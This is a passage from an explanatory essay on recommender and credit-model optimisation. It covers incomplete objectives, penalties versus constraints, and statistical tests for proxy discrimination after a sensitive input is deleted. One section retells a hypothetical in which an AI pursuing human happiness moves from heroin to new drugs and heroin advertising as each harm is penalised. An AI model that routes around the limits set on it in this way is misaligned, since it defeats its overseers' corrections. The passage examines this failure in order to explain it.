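A feed also selects many posts, not just one. In the last row of the table, 10% of the options are unethical, and they fill 39% of the top 200 places but rank first 87% of the time. If posts behaved the same way, an audit of everything a feed displays would understate the share of harmful posts at the top. Whether they do depends on how strongly harm and engagement are correlated, which field experiments have measured for some kinds of harm.

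The set of posts available to rank isn't fixed, because people write posts to suit the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement by investing in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. Posts with more quality also tend to have more tricks, both in the model's equilibrium and in a Twitter dataset. This partly supports using engagement as a signal of quality, but in some cases in the model, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than random recommendations. Making tricks harder to use can even lower the average quality of what people read. In Beale and colleagues' terms, η depends on the objective, so a count of harmful posts under one ranking can't be assumed to hold under another.

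El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose requests drift towards whatever the system has already shown them. They score 100,000 recommendation algorithms with a test that underestimates this drift, and compare the results with the true scores. Although the correlation is 0.8, the algorithm with the highest test score has a true score of only 986, while the best algorithm has a true score of 56,539. They acknowledge that this is a toy model, but it shows that a test on a fixed log can miss a cost that builds up over many recommendations.

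### An objective that mentions only some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a version of the argument that involves no random draws. They consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could still trade a little of a missing attribute for more of an included one.

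In one published example, a recommender has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement might start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. Optimizing only revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5, then lowers it to about 14 as diversity and well-being approach zero. An operator who watched only the early results would conclude that the objective was working.

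A second theorem gives the conditions under which this decline has no limit. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition usually holds when each attribute matters less the more of it there is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to require the machine to hold every attribute missing from its objective constant. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but this is difficult because the list of missing attributes is long and partly unknown. The other is for people to keep changing the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Retraining a feed every day is not enough by itself for this second remedy, because it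 updates the predictions but can leave the objective unchanged.

### Constraints and penalties

An operator who can measure harm, H, has two ways to include it in the optimisation. One is to subtract a penalty from the objective, and the other is to impose a constraint:

Penalty: maximise A(s) − λH(s)

Constraint: maximise A(s), subject to H(s) ≤ ε

When a ranking objective penalises harm, enough engagement can outweigh any amount of it. According to Packt Hub, Mark Zuckerberg published a plan in 2018 for Facebook's news feed to demote "borderline" posts. Demotion is a penalty, so a borderline post with very high predicted engagement can still rank well. A constraint would exclude any post that exceeds a set limit on harm, regardless of engagement.

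If the penalty equalled the hidden cost C exactly, ethical and unethical strategies would again have the same distribution of scores, and Υ would return to 1. In practice, someone has to choose the penalty weight λ, and a suitable value may not exist. Suppose three possible feeds have engagement of 50, 60 and 100 and harm of 0, 4 and 10, and the operator wants the most engagement with harm no higher than 4. The middle feed meets that goal, but it outscores the first only if λ is below 2.5 and the third only if λ is above about 6.7, so no value of λ selects it.

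Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove the same point in *Position* for a problem with one continuous variable, where every fixed penalty either ignores the limit or goes much further than it requires. They recommend methods that enforce the limit directly. One of these raises λ during training while the system exceeds the limit and lowers λ while the system is below it. A stated limit also makes it easier to hold the operator to account, because outsiders can check whether the system meets it, while a reduction in λ can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit softer preferences, and that a system can meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data.

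Constraints also have a weakness, because the best permitted solution tends to lie exactly on the limit. If a feed below the limit could gain engagement by becoming slightly more harmful, the more harmful feed would score higher and still be permitted. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new building, where the most profitable plan includes only that minimum. Within the permitted range, a constraint gives no reason to prefer a better option to a worse one. A feed that may show up to 5% harmful posts will therefore show about 5% if those posts attract more engagement than their replacements.

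### The nearest unblocked strategy

An operator can only limit the harms that somebody has thought of. When one harmful option is blocked, an optimiser tends to choose the closest option that is not, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. It begins with jokes and chores. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would score higher, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. The best remaining plan is to give people cocaine. After further penalties, the best plan is to invent a drug that is not on the list, then to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty removes one option without changing the goal that made it score well.

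Arbital lists three conditions for this: the system searches for whatever best meets some criterion, there are too many options for anyone to list, and the programmers cannot completely specify what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent. A feed meets all three conditions. If a platform demotes one style of misleading headline, some other style will be the most engaging one left, and writers will have a reason to find it.

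Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies on the same page that nobody is likely to build an advanced AI by maximising one quantity and patching the bad results, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He takes the problem as a reason to abandon such designs. Recommenders are much simpler than the systems he has in mind, and some already rank items by an engagement score with added demotions.

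### How this compares with deleting an input

Deleting an input is much like blocking a strategy. The objective stays the same in both cases, so the optimisation moves to the best remaining substitute. As with proxies, this can happen without anyone intending it. Laufer and colleagues point out that a cost may be missing from an objective through carelessness or by design, and that the reason can't be determined from the optimisation problem alone.

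Deleting an input deprives the model of information, which can make its scores wrong for some people. When the objective leaves out a harm, the model can favour harmful choices even if all its predictions are correct. For example, a feed that promotes an upsetting post may have predicted its clicks perfectly, and better data would only help it find more such posts. Restoring a deleted gender field would remove the need for substitutes but would not lower the post's ranking. Penalising the harm in the objective would lower it, though the model would still use the substitutes.

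Removing a sensitive input can make it harder for a system to account for ethical costs. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a fixed weighted score must fail when a requirement applies in only one of two situations and the score's components are identical in both. For example, a post about extreme dieting might be acceptable for an adult but not for a child. If the operator has deleted age, the system can apply the stricter rule to children alone only if other inputs reveal age, and the rule then depends on a proxy.

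Adding only the expected penalty to an objective can also encourage proxies. Beale and colleagues' hidden penalty arises when stakeholders find out what a company has done. Two insurance rules might overcharge the same drivers, one by using first names and the other by combining dozens of ordinary details. A journalist can expose the first by changing the name on a form, as the newspaper did with Mohammed Smith. The second is harder to discover, so its expected penalty is lower, and an insurer whose objective included only that penalty would favour it.

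## How proxies are detected

Finding a proxy made up of dozens of ordinary details requires statistical tests. Some tests show whether the remaining inputs reveal the deleted attribute. Others show whether the model uses that information, or whether an input affects the model's output only because it stands in for the attribute.

Tschantz distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how accurately someone could reconstruct a removed input from a remaining one. Proxy use means that the remaining input helps determine the model's output. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, illustrate the difference with face recognition. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from the photographs in a face-recognition dataset, so the photographs have the capacity to act as a proxy for race, but a system trained on them may not use that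 capacity to disadvantage a racial group. An auditor who measures only capacity will therefore flag some harmless models.

### What the remaining inputs reveal

The simplest measure of capacity is the correlation between an input and the deleted attribute S, which captures how closely the two follow a straight line. Mutual information also captures relationships that are not straight lines:

I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X)

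H(S) is the uncertainty about a person's S, measured in bits, and H(S | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the auditor knows X. If half of all users are women, an input that reveals gender exactly has 1 bit of mutual information with gender, and an input unrelated to gender has 0 bits.

Both measures usually compare one input at a time with S. Ceccon and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict S from all the remaining inputs together and report its AUC. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen person with S = 1 higher than one with S = 0, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the earlier job advertisement example, 80% of users with S = 1 and 20% of the others had a certain trait. That trait has a correlation of 0.6 with S, a mutual information of 0.28 bits and an AUC of 0.80. Three such traits together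 have an AUC of 0.94, which an auditor would miss by testing each trait separately.

A recommender's embeddings need the same treatment, because an engineer cannot look up what any single number in an embedding means. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict S from the whole embedding, and researchers have used this method on a podcast recommender. The auditor has to score the probe on people it was not trained on, since a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and appear to find information about S that the embedding does not contain.

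A probe can also be too simple to detect a proxy. In the earlier example of French and German speakers, language and country together identify every immigrant. If the two countries have equal numbers of users, a linear probe gets an AUC of 0.5 whatever weights it uses, while a decision tree gets 1. A low AUC from one kind of classifier therefore doesn't rule out a proxy, because the ranking model may be more flexible than the probe.

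False alarms are the more common problem. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", because almost any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated and an auditor can choose among many measures and populations. He imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a company markets a hiring tool worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which population's correlation should count. Tschantz concludes that auditors should focus on inputs that have the most capacity or show other signs of proxy discrimination.

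### Small groups and small pockets

A single figure for a whole population can also miss an input that reveals a lot about a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes testing for the most revealing part of an input rather than its average effect. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

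The test divides the values of an input X into regions and measures what share of the people in each region belong to a given group. It flags the input if the share in any region reaches a threshold T:

max over regions R of P(S = 1 | X in R) ≥ T

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

π is the group's share of everyone in the data. B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, measured as how many times more likely group members are than other people to fall in the region. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a random person belongs to the group are π/(1 − π), and learning that the person is in the region multiplies those odds by B. Converting the result to a probability gives T.

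If an auditor sets B at 19, T is 19 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 9.5), or 0.95, for a group that makes up half of the population. For a group that makes up 3%, it is 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37. An input is a proxy for membership of the small group if some region of it is 37% members, because going from 3% to 37% multiplies the odds of membership by about 19, the same as going from 50% to 95%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require evidence of strength 614 for the small group but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80% of the population, so it would miss most proxies for minorities.

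Each category of an input such as country of birth can be a region. For a numerical input, the auditor might divide the range into ten bins with equal numbers of people. Using smaller bins can reveal smaller concentrations of members, but it also produces more false alarms. If each bin held one person, at least one bin would contain only members, whatever the input was. Sharma therefore suggests comparing T with a cautious lower estimate of each region's share and ignoring regions with very few people.

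Sharma compared the test with older measures on sets of 10,000 simulated people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. In one simulated input, the share of members rose steadily with the value. In another it jumped within a single pocket, and the last was a yes-or-no input that was "yes" for only 1% of people. With B at 19, the threshold was 0.826. The results for one fairly high setting of the association were as follows:

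| Simulated input | Highest share of members in a region | AUC | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
| Pocket | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

All three inputs exceed the threshold, but only the first looks like a proxy by every measure. At a weaker setting, the highest shares fell to between 0.74 and 0.81, so none of the three would have exceeded the threshold.

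The rare value scores badly on the older measures because they average over everyone, and it gives almost no information about the 99% of people who lack it. If 85% of those who have it are members, the correlation is still only about 0.16 and the AUC 0.52. The older measures miss the pocket because the chance of membership rises and then falls across the range. If members of a group are mostly about 40 years old, for example, a straight line fitted to membership against age is nearly flat. The AUC in the table has the same weakness because it measures only whether higher values go with membership. A classifier flexible enough to single out a pocket containing a tenth of the population would reach an AUC of about 0.71, but no classifier could do much better than 0.52 with the rare value alone.

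In the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records, Sharma found that birth in the United States has higher mutual information with being an Asian or Pacific Islander than birth in China, India or Vietnam does. Most people in the data were born in the United States, so that value shifts the odds slightly for many people. Birth in Vietnam is far more revealing, but it applies to few people. A lender who ranked these values by mutual information would therefore start with birth in the United States, even though it reveals less about any one person's race.

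The test's result depends heavily on B. In Californian census data, Sharma set B at 3 and found that education was a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race". The group makes up 11.7% of the data, which gives a threshold of 0.28, and the cautious estimate of its share among people without a high-school diploma was 0.29. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 0.72 and education would have passed easily. Sharma recommends setting B based on inputs that lenders already agree are acceptable, such as credit scores. This keeps the test consistent with current practice but also carries over any errors in that practice.

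The test checks one input at a time, so it misses proxies that several inputs form together. In the job-advertisement example, each trait is four times as common among users with S = 1. That ratio is far below 19, so the test would pass all three traits, even though the odds that a user with all three has S = 1 are 64 to 1. The test also doesn't examine the model, so it can flag an input that the model never uses. Sharma has a method for adjusting flagged inputs instead of deleting them.

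### Whether the model uses what the inputs reveal

A direct way to test whether a model uses an input is to change that input and see whether the output changes. This requires only the ability to run the model, but it can mislead when several inputs act together. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) examine the model's internals instead.

One of their examples is based on the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to predict pregnancy and advertise baby products. Suppose a shop predicts pregnancy the same way and sends advertisements to the pregnant customers who look at them. To hide this, it also sends them to customers who are not pregnant and never look at advertisements. If half of the pregnant customers and half of the others look at advertisements, half of each group receives them, so receiving them is not correlated with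 pregnancy. The shop's program still predicts who is pregnant and uses that prediction to decide who receives the advertisements.

Datta and colleagues therefore split a program into a component and the rest of the program, which takes the component's result as an input. They measure the association between the component's result C and the attribute S as

d(C, S) = 1 − [H(C | S) + H(S | C)] / H(C, S)

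where H(C, S) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The influence of a component is the probability that the final decision changes when one person's value of C is replaced by that of another person chosen at random. Suppose a model recommends a job to users for whom C is "yes" and who have been active that week. If C is "yes" for half of the users and, independently, half have been active, the influence is 0.25. The swap changes C half of the time, and the change matters only for the active half. Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use requires both properties at once. A model has proxy use if any single component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ, and the auditor chooses both thresholds.

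The definition requires association in both directions to limit false alarms. Enough inputs together can predict almost any attribute, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model. If only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, the full postcode is not a proxy under this definition, because race does not determine the rest of it, but a component that uses only the last digit is.

Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four seemingly reasonable requirements at once. The definition must count using S itself as proxy use, and also count replacing S with a perfect prediction of it. Adding an input that the model ignores must not change whether the model counts as using a proxy, and a model whose inputs are all unrelated to S must not count.

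The French and German example shows the conflict. A program could compare language with country to work out who is an immigrant, then combine that answer with the language to recover the country. Its output is simply the country, which in that example is unrelated to being an immigrant. A program that reads the country directly has exactly the same outputs, yet the properties require that the first program count as using a proxy and the second not. Datta and colleagues conclude that a test has to examine how the program is written, with the drawback that two models with identical outputs can receive different verdicts.

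Their search calculates the association and influence of every component of a model and reports the components that exceed both thresholds. They prove that it finds every case of proxy use that fits the definition for the kinds of component it considers. To test the search, they trained one decision tree to predict students' alcohol use and inserted it at random places in another tree that predicted grades. The search found it each time.

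They also ran the search on a decision tree trained to predict income from the Adult data without marital status. It found a strong proxy in an input called "relationship", which was essentially a more detailed version of marital status. When they deleted that input and retrained the tree, a new, weaker proxy appeared, made of age, sex and capital losses, as the omitted-variable formula would suggest. A person checking the list of inputs would have had little reason to suspect that combination.

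An auditor could not simply run this method on a feed like LinkedIn's. It requires the full model, a representative set of inputs and data on S, and it assumes that the operator is not trying to evade detection. The number of components can grow exponentially with the size of the model, and Datta and colleagues say that large neural networks will need new techniques. The search can also miss many proxies that each have little influence but have a lot together.

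*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same team, describes an alternative by Adler and colleagues that does not need access to the model's internal workings. This method obscures everything in the data that relates to the protected attribute and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the model relied on proxies. The method uses a chosen set of algorithms to learn how the attribute relates to the other inputs before obscuring them, so it can miss relationships that those algorithms cannot learn.

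### Proxies spread over many inputs

For linear regression, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to search combinations of inputs quickly. A linear model adds up terms of the form βᵢXᵢ. They define a component as any sum that includes each term wholly, partly or not at all:

C = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

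Partial terms are necessary because half of one term plus all of another may track S better than either alone. Association is the squared correlation between C and S. Influence is the variance of C divided by the variance of the model's output.

The search then becomes a geometry problem. If each term is an arrow whose squared length is its variance, a component's association with S is the squared cosine of the angle between their arrows. The auditor looks for the longest arrow that the terms can form within a cone around S. Finding this arrow exactly can be difficult, and the standard software sometimes stopped early. Yeom and colleagues therefore also give an approximate version, which took less than a second on their data. If it finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the thresholds, but it can raise false alarms because it overestimates influence.

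Researchers tested an exact and an approximate search for proxies on data from a model that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the model, so they built a regression that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. With an association threshold of 0.02 for race, the exact search found a component with an influence of 0.23, while the approximate search put the upper limit on influence at 0.67. An auditor who set the influence threshold at 0.5 would have received a false alarm from the approximate search. The researchers found only weak proxies for race and gender.

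The second dataset, which covers 1,994 American communities and was used to predict rates of violent crime, gave a very different result. Yeom and colleagues removed the variables that directly measured race, which left 90 usable inputs, and defined S as the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The single input most closely related to S had an association of 0.73. A component made of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. As ordinary correlations, the two associations are about 0.85 and 0.92. An engineer who deleted only the input most closely related to S would therefore leave most of the inputs needed to form a strong proxy.

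Another component in the same model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied 14.5 times as much as the final prediction. This can happen when other terms cancel most of the component's effect. Such a component may be a false alarm if the cancellation leaves the people affected no worse off, but the influence figure alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. They also let an auditor exempt one input as legitimate, so that the search reports only proxies which that input does not explain. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago data, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. Exempting an input made little difference in the crime data, where many related inputs could substitute for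 the exempted one. The method covers only linear models and linear relationships.

### Whether an input stands in for the deleted one

A component can track S and influence the output without being a substitute for S. Tschantz imagines a gym that predicts which exit its customers will use. The locker room a customer uses reveals their sex and changes the prediction, so it meets Datta and colleagues' definition. But it presumably helps because of the room's location, and it would help just as much if the model already had everyone's sex as an input.

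An auditor can check whether an input substitutes for a removed variable S by comparing models trained with and without S. If the model relies on the input less once S is available, the input was at least partly a substitute. Tschantz traces this test to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the auditor would have to compare some measure of the input's influence instead.

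The comparison can flag an input as a proxy even when it reveals nothing about S. In an example from Tschantz, S and an unrelated input both predict the outcome, and the model needs only one of them to be accurate enough. It uses S when allowed, because the other input costs more to obtain, and switches to the other input when S is forbidden.

The comparison can also miss real proxies. Some training methods keep every input that correlates with the outcome, so they may keep using a proxy alongside S. Others, such as lasso regression, tend to set some weights to exactly zero. If two inputs are nearly identical, lasso may drop either one, so the test result can depend on small random variations in the data.

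Detection is also difficult when the attribute and the input have a common cause. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring algorithm that estimates applicants' qualifications from the vocabulary in their letters. They suppose that education widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. The algorithm then disadvantages religious applicants, but this is not proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because vocabulary predicts qualifications through education, not through religion. The two-model test could still report a proxy. Religion and vocabulary are both imperfect signs of education, so adding religion to the model would reduce the weight on vocabulary.

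Tschantz also suggests an experiment to test whether a model uses an input because of the input's relationship with S. The auditor removes that relationship from some copies of the training data, retrains on each copy, and checks whether the model stops using the input. There is no standard way to remove the relationship, and different ways may give different answers.

### Tests that need a causal graph

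Another approach is to state in advance what causes what. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), an earlier paper by Kilbertus and others, defines a proxy as something that S influences, directly or through other variables, and that people have decided to label as a proxy. A model is free of proxy discrimination based on V if setting V to any value gives the same distribution of predictions:

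P(Ŷ | do(V = v)) = P(Ŷ | do(V = v′)) for all v and v′

The "do" means that someone sets V to a value from outside, rather than selecting people who already have that value. Anything V influences then changes as well.

A causal test can give a different result from editing one field in the model's input. Weerts and colleagues consider a model that selects programmers and weights years of experience heavily and degree subject very little. Editing the subject on an application changes little. But if studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, setting everyone's subject to computer science would raise their experience and therefore their scores. The causal test counts this indirect effect, which a test of direct influence misses. Conversely, if V raises a score directly but lowers it by the same amount through another input, the causal test finds no effect.

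The definition also excludes proxies that share a cause with S. Tschantz mentions an employer who prefers applicants willing to gather shopping carts, because they are likely to have low healthcare costs. Good health explains both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. The willingness would therefore not count as a proxy for healthcare costs, even though an employer could use it very effectively to screen out people with health problems.

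The main obstacle is obtaining the causal graph. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that the test depends on a valid graph, and observational data alone cannot in general establish which graph is right. If the graph omits a common cause, the test can produce a false alarm or miss a proxy. Kilbertus partly addresses this with tools that calculate how unfair a supposedly fair model could be if hidden causes of a given strength existed. These tools show how sensitive the test's result is to hidden causes, but someone still has to judge how strong those causes might be.

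### Explaining a single decision

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses logic to detect proxies in individual decisions, such as a loan refusal, rather than in a model's average behaviour. The method looks for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the person's other details are. If everyone who could have those facts has the same value of the removed input S, the explanation depends on S without mentioning it.

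Sonna and Grastien give an example from a German credit dataset. The model rates a man called Yahya as a good risk, and one explanation consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last credit, that he wants a car and that he is single. Gender is not in the explanation, but no single woman in the data borrows for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men. They classify it as proxy discrimination.

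The rule about single women is false in the real world, and the method's warning depends on a gap in the dataset. The method can also miss proxies, because it recognises only inferences that hold with certainty. It would not count a set of facts that identified a man with 99% probability. Sonna and Grastien then apply a separate test of fairness and find that a woman with a corresponding explanation would also be rated a good risk, so they judge the decision about Yahya fair. They present the work as a proof of concept, using a very small neural network and data reduced to ten yes-or-no features.

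### Testing without the attribute

All these methods need information about S, including those that test models which never receive it:

| Method | Access to the model | Information about S |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, mutual information or AUC | None | S for a sample of people |
| Probe | The embeddings | S for a sample of users |
| Sharma's test | None | S, or an estimate of it |
| Datta and colleagues' search | The full model | S for a representative sample |
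| Yeom and colleagues' search | The weights | How S varies with every input |
| Training with and without S | The training method and data | S for the training data |
| Causal graph | Ability to run the model | What S influences, and how |
| Logical explanations | The full model in logical form | Rules that link S to the inputs |

An operator who deletes an attribute for privacy, or never collects it, cannot check whether proxies for it remain. LinkedIn was in this position in 2020 for many protected categories. Sonna and Grastien prove that their method finds no proxies if the auditor's background knowledge does not include the attribute, S.

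American lenders often estimate race instead. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname and of the area where that person lives to calculate a probability for each racial group. Some lenders use a version that also includes first names.

Such estimates make strong proxies look weaker. Suppose half of the population belongs to a group, and the estimate averages 0.9 for members and 0.1 for everyone else. In a region where 95% of people are members, the average estimate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. Sharma's threshold for B = 19 is 0.95, so the test would miss a proxy it should catch. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 0.86. To calculate how far to lower it, the auditor needs a sample of people whose group is known, so the correction reduces the need for real data but doesn't remove it.

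The correction also assumes that errors in the estimate are unrelated to the input being tested. This assumption fails when the estimate is made from that input. If a lender uses BISG to test whether ZIP codes are a proxy for race, the test partly compares the ZIP code with itself, because the estimate already varies with the ZIP code. An auditor would have the same problem if they guessed users' gender from their first names to test whether a feed treats first names as a proxy for gender.

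Datta and colleagues argue that inferring a sensitive attribute to stop a model from inferring it is justified because the purpose is different, and they suggest that an internal auditor or a trusted third party do it. Sharma notes that nobody has definitively settled whether American lenders may legally use demographic data even while developing a model, if the finished model never receives it.

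Kilbertus describes a way to test a model without revealing the attribute to the model's operator. Users supply the attribute in encrypted form, and an outside body uses secure multi-party computation to check the model's fairness without seeing the users' data or the model. This protects the data users supply, but they must still be willing to state their race or religion.

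## Recommenders and credit models retrained without a sensitive input

A company that holds data on a sensitive attribute can measure the effect of removing that attribute from a model by training the model twice on the same log, once with the attribute and once without. Apart from chance variation in training, any difference between the two versions comes from the removal. Outsiders rarely have data on users' gender, and companies that have it seldom publish such comparisons, but four researchers at Spotify have published one for podcasts.

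### Gender in a podcast recommender

In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Beattie, Lin and colleagues retrained a production-level neural network with and without users' gender as an input. The network picks candidate podcasts for each user, and later stages rank them. Its other inputs are facts about the user, the podcast's identity and whether the user responded well to it. It produces an embedding for every user and every podcast. The team compared the embeddings of 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States and of 31,181 English-language podcasts.

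A linear classifier identified users' gender from their embeddings with 99.3% accuracy when gender was an input to the model. When it was not, accuracy was 82.9% according to the paper's table and 82.2% according to its text. Half of the users are women, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier therefore kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing after gender was removed. The remaining information must come from listening records or from the other facts about users, which the paper does not list.

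As shown earlier, when an outcome depends only on the deleted input, the share of the gap that returns equals the R². If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for women and men, an accuracy of 82 to 83% corresponds to an R² of about a half. This is only a rough guide to how much of the gap would return, since what people listen to depends on much more than gender.

Deletion had even less effect on the podcast embeddings. Beattie and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the top three podcasts in each user's history and trained a classifier to predict the user's gender from that average. The classifier was 83.2% accurate with embeddings from the first version and 82.9% accurate with those from the second. Companies often reuse such embeddings in other systems, so a team that had deleted gender from its own model could reintroduce the information by importing them.

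Overall accuracy changed little, but the error rates for women and men changed more. After the deletion, the classifier mistook 11.3% of women for men, down from 17.9%, and 23.7% of men for women, up from 15.7%.

### True crime and sports

The team then examined two genres with very uneven audiences. Women listen to more true crime, and men listen to more sports. For each podcast, the team subtracted its average similarity to men's embeddings from its average similarity to women's, then added up the differences for each genre.

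| Measure | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| True crime, total lean towards women | 90.9 | 74.0 |
| Sports, total lean towards men | 521.3 | 406.6 |
| Difference between the genres | 612.3 | 480.6 |
| The same difference per podcast, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Deleting gender reduced true crime's lean by 19% and sports' lean by 22%, so gender probably shapes the embeddings less than before. The last row hardly changed because the leans of individual podcasts shrank along with the gap between the genres, so the genres are still about as easy to tell apart by lean. If there are more sports podcasts than true crime podcasts, the totals exaggerate the contrast between the two genres. On a measure that averages over podcasts, sports leaned only about 1.7 times as strongly as true crime in the version with gender.

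That second measure requires a line through the embedding from "male" to "female", and the measured effect of deletion depends on how the researchers draw it. With a line between the average man and the average woman, the gap between the genres fell from 0.37 to 0.34. With a line from a classifier trained on a random sample of users, it rose from 0.27 to 0.32. With a line from a classifier trained on the 400 users whose embeddings were most typical of their gender, it fell from 0.36 to 0.18. An auditor who tried only one line could report that deletion had reduced the gap a lot, reduced it slightly or widened it. The largest drop is the least reliable result, because after deletion that classifier correctly identified the gender of only 73.6% of test users.

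The researchers also applied the classifier trained on random users to the podcasts themselves. It labelled 91% of sports podcasts as male both with and without gender. The share of true crime podcasts it labelled as female rose from 87% to 89% without gender, but this need not mean a stronger association, because the classifier labelled more podcasts of every kind as female. Among podcasts whose audience was only just over half female, the share labelled as female rose from 71% to 87%.

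Beattie and colleagues conclude that deleting the gender input is a "superficial" way to remove gender from the embeddings, though it could be a first step towards amplifying it less. They also question whether all of the association should go, since recommendations that match people's habits can be useful. But the model might also steer users towards gendered listening that they would not otherwise have chosen. For example, if a woman has never played true crime but her favourite cookery podcasts are popular with women who have, the model may recommend true crime to her. The published measurements don't show how often this happens.

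### From embeddings to recommendation lists

The Spotify study did not examine the final ranking, and a classifier may find gender in an embedding even if gender has little influence on which podcasts reach the top of the list. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tried to infer users' traits from the recommendations themselves. They used LightGCN, a recommender that learns from records of who interacted with which items, to produce 20 recommendations for each user in several public datasets. The recommender never received the users' traits, so its lists can't be compared with those from a version that did.

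By the usual count, about 72% of the users in MovieLens-1M, a film ratings dataset, are men, 35% are aged 25 to 34 and 13% are students. These are the largest gender, age and occupation groups, so always guessing them would be right that often. The table compares these base rates with the highest accuracies that Zhang and Liu obtained. For the other two datasets, it gives the lowest possible base rate, one divided by the number of groups.

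| Dataset and trait | Lists alone | Lists and other data | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, gender | 71% | 76% | 72% |
| MovieLens-1M, age (7 groups) | 35% | 47% | 35% |
| MovieLens-1M, occupation (21 groups) | 13% | 21% | 13% |
| LastFM-1k (music), gender | 57% | 65% | at least 50% |
| Book-Crossing (books), age (7 groups) | 18% | 24% | at least 14% |

On MovieLens, predicting traits from the lists alone was no more accurate than always guessing the largest group. Adding information from the films' titles raised the accuracy for gender to 74%. The best results also required the viewing records of other users whose traits were known. The 76% accuracy for gender that Zhang and Liu treat as evidence that lists expose personal information is only about four points above the base rate. The improvements for age and occupation are larger, at about 12 and 8 points.

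Accuracy can understate what a list reveals when one group is much larger than the other. A classifier might give most men higher scores than most women and still be no more accurate than labeling everyone a man. AUC would show that separation more clearly.

Recommendations can also be unequal between groups even when they reveal little about any one person. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of men and women and shows a job advertisement to a group that is 60% men. Guessing "man" for every viewer would be right only 60% of the time, yet men would be 50% more likely than women to see the advertisement. To find out whether removing the sensitive input reduced that inequality, the platform would have to compare who sees the advertisement under the models trained with and without it.

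Offline tests also hold people's behaviour fixed. Once a retrained recommender goes live, users respond to different lists, and their responses become training data for the next round. If women receive fewer true-crime recommendations, they may play less true crime, and it would then be harder to infer their gender from their histories. But if a gendered pattern survives the deletion, repeated recommendations could strengthen it. The Spotify experiment cannot show which would happen, because the team kept all its training and analysis offline, citing the sensitivity of changing gender bias in a live system.

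### When deleting more inputs helps

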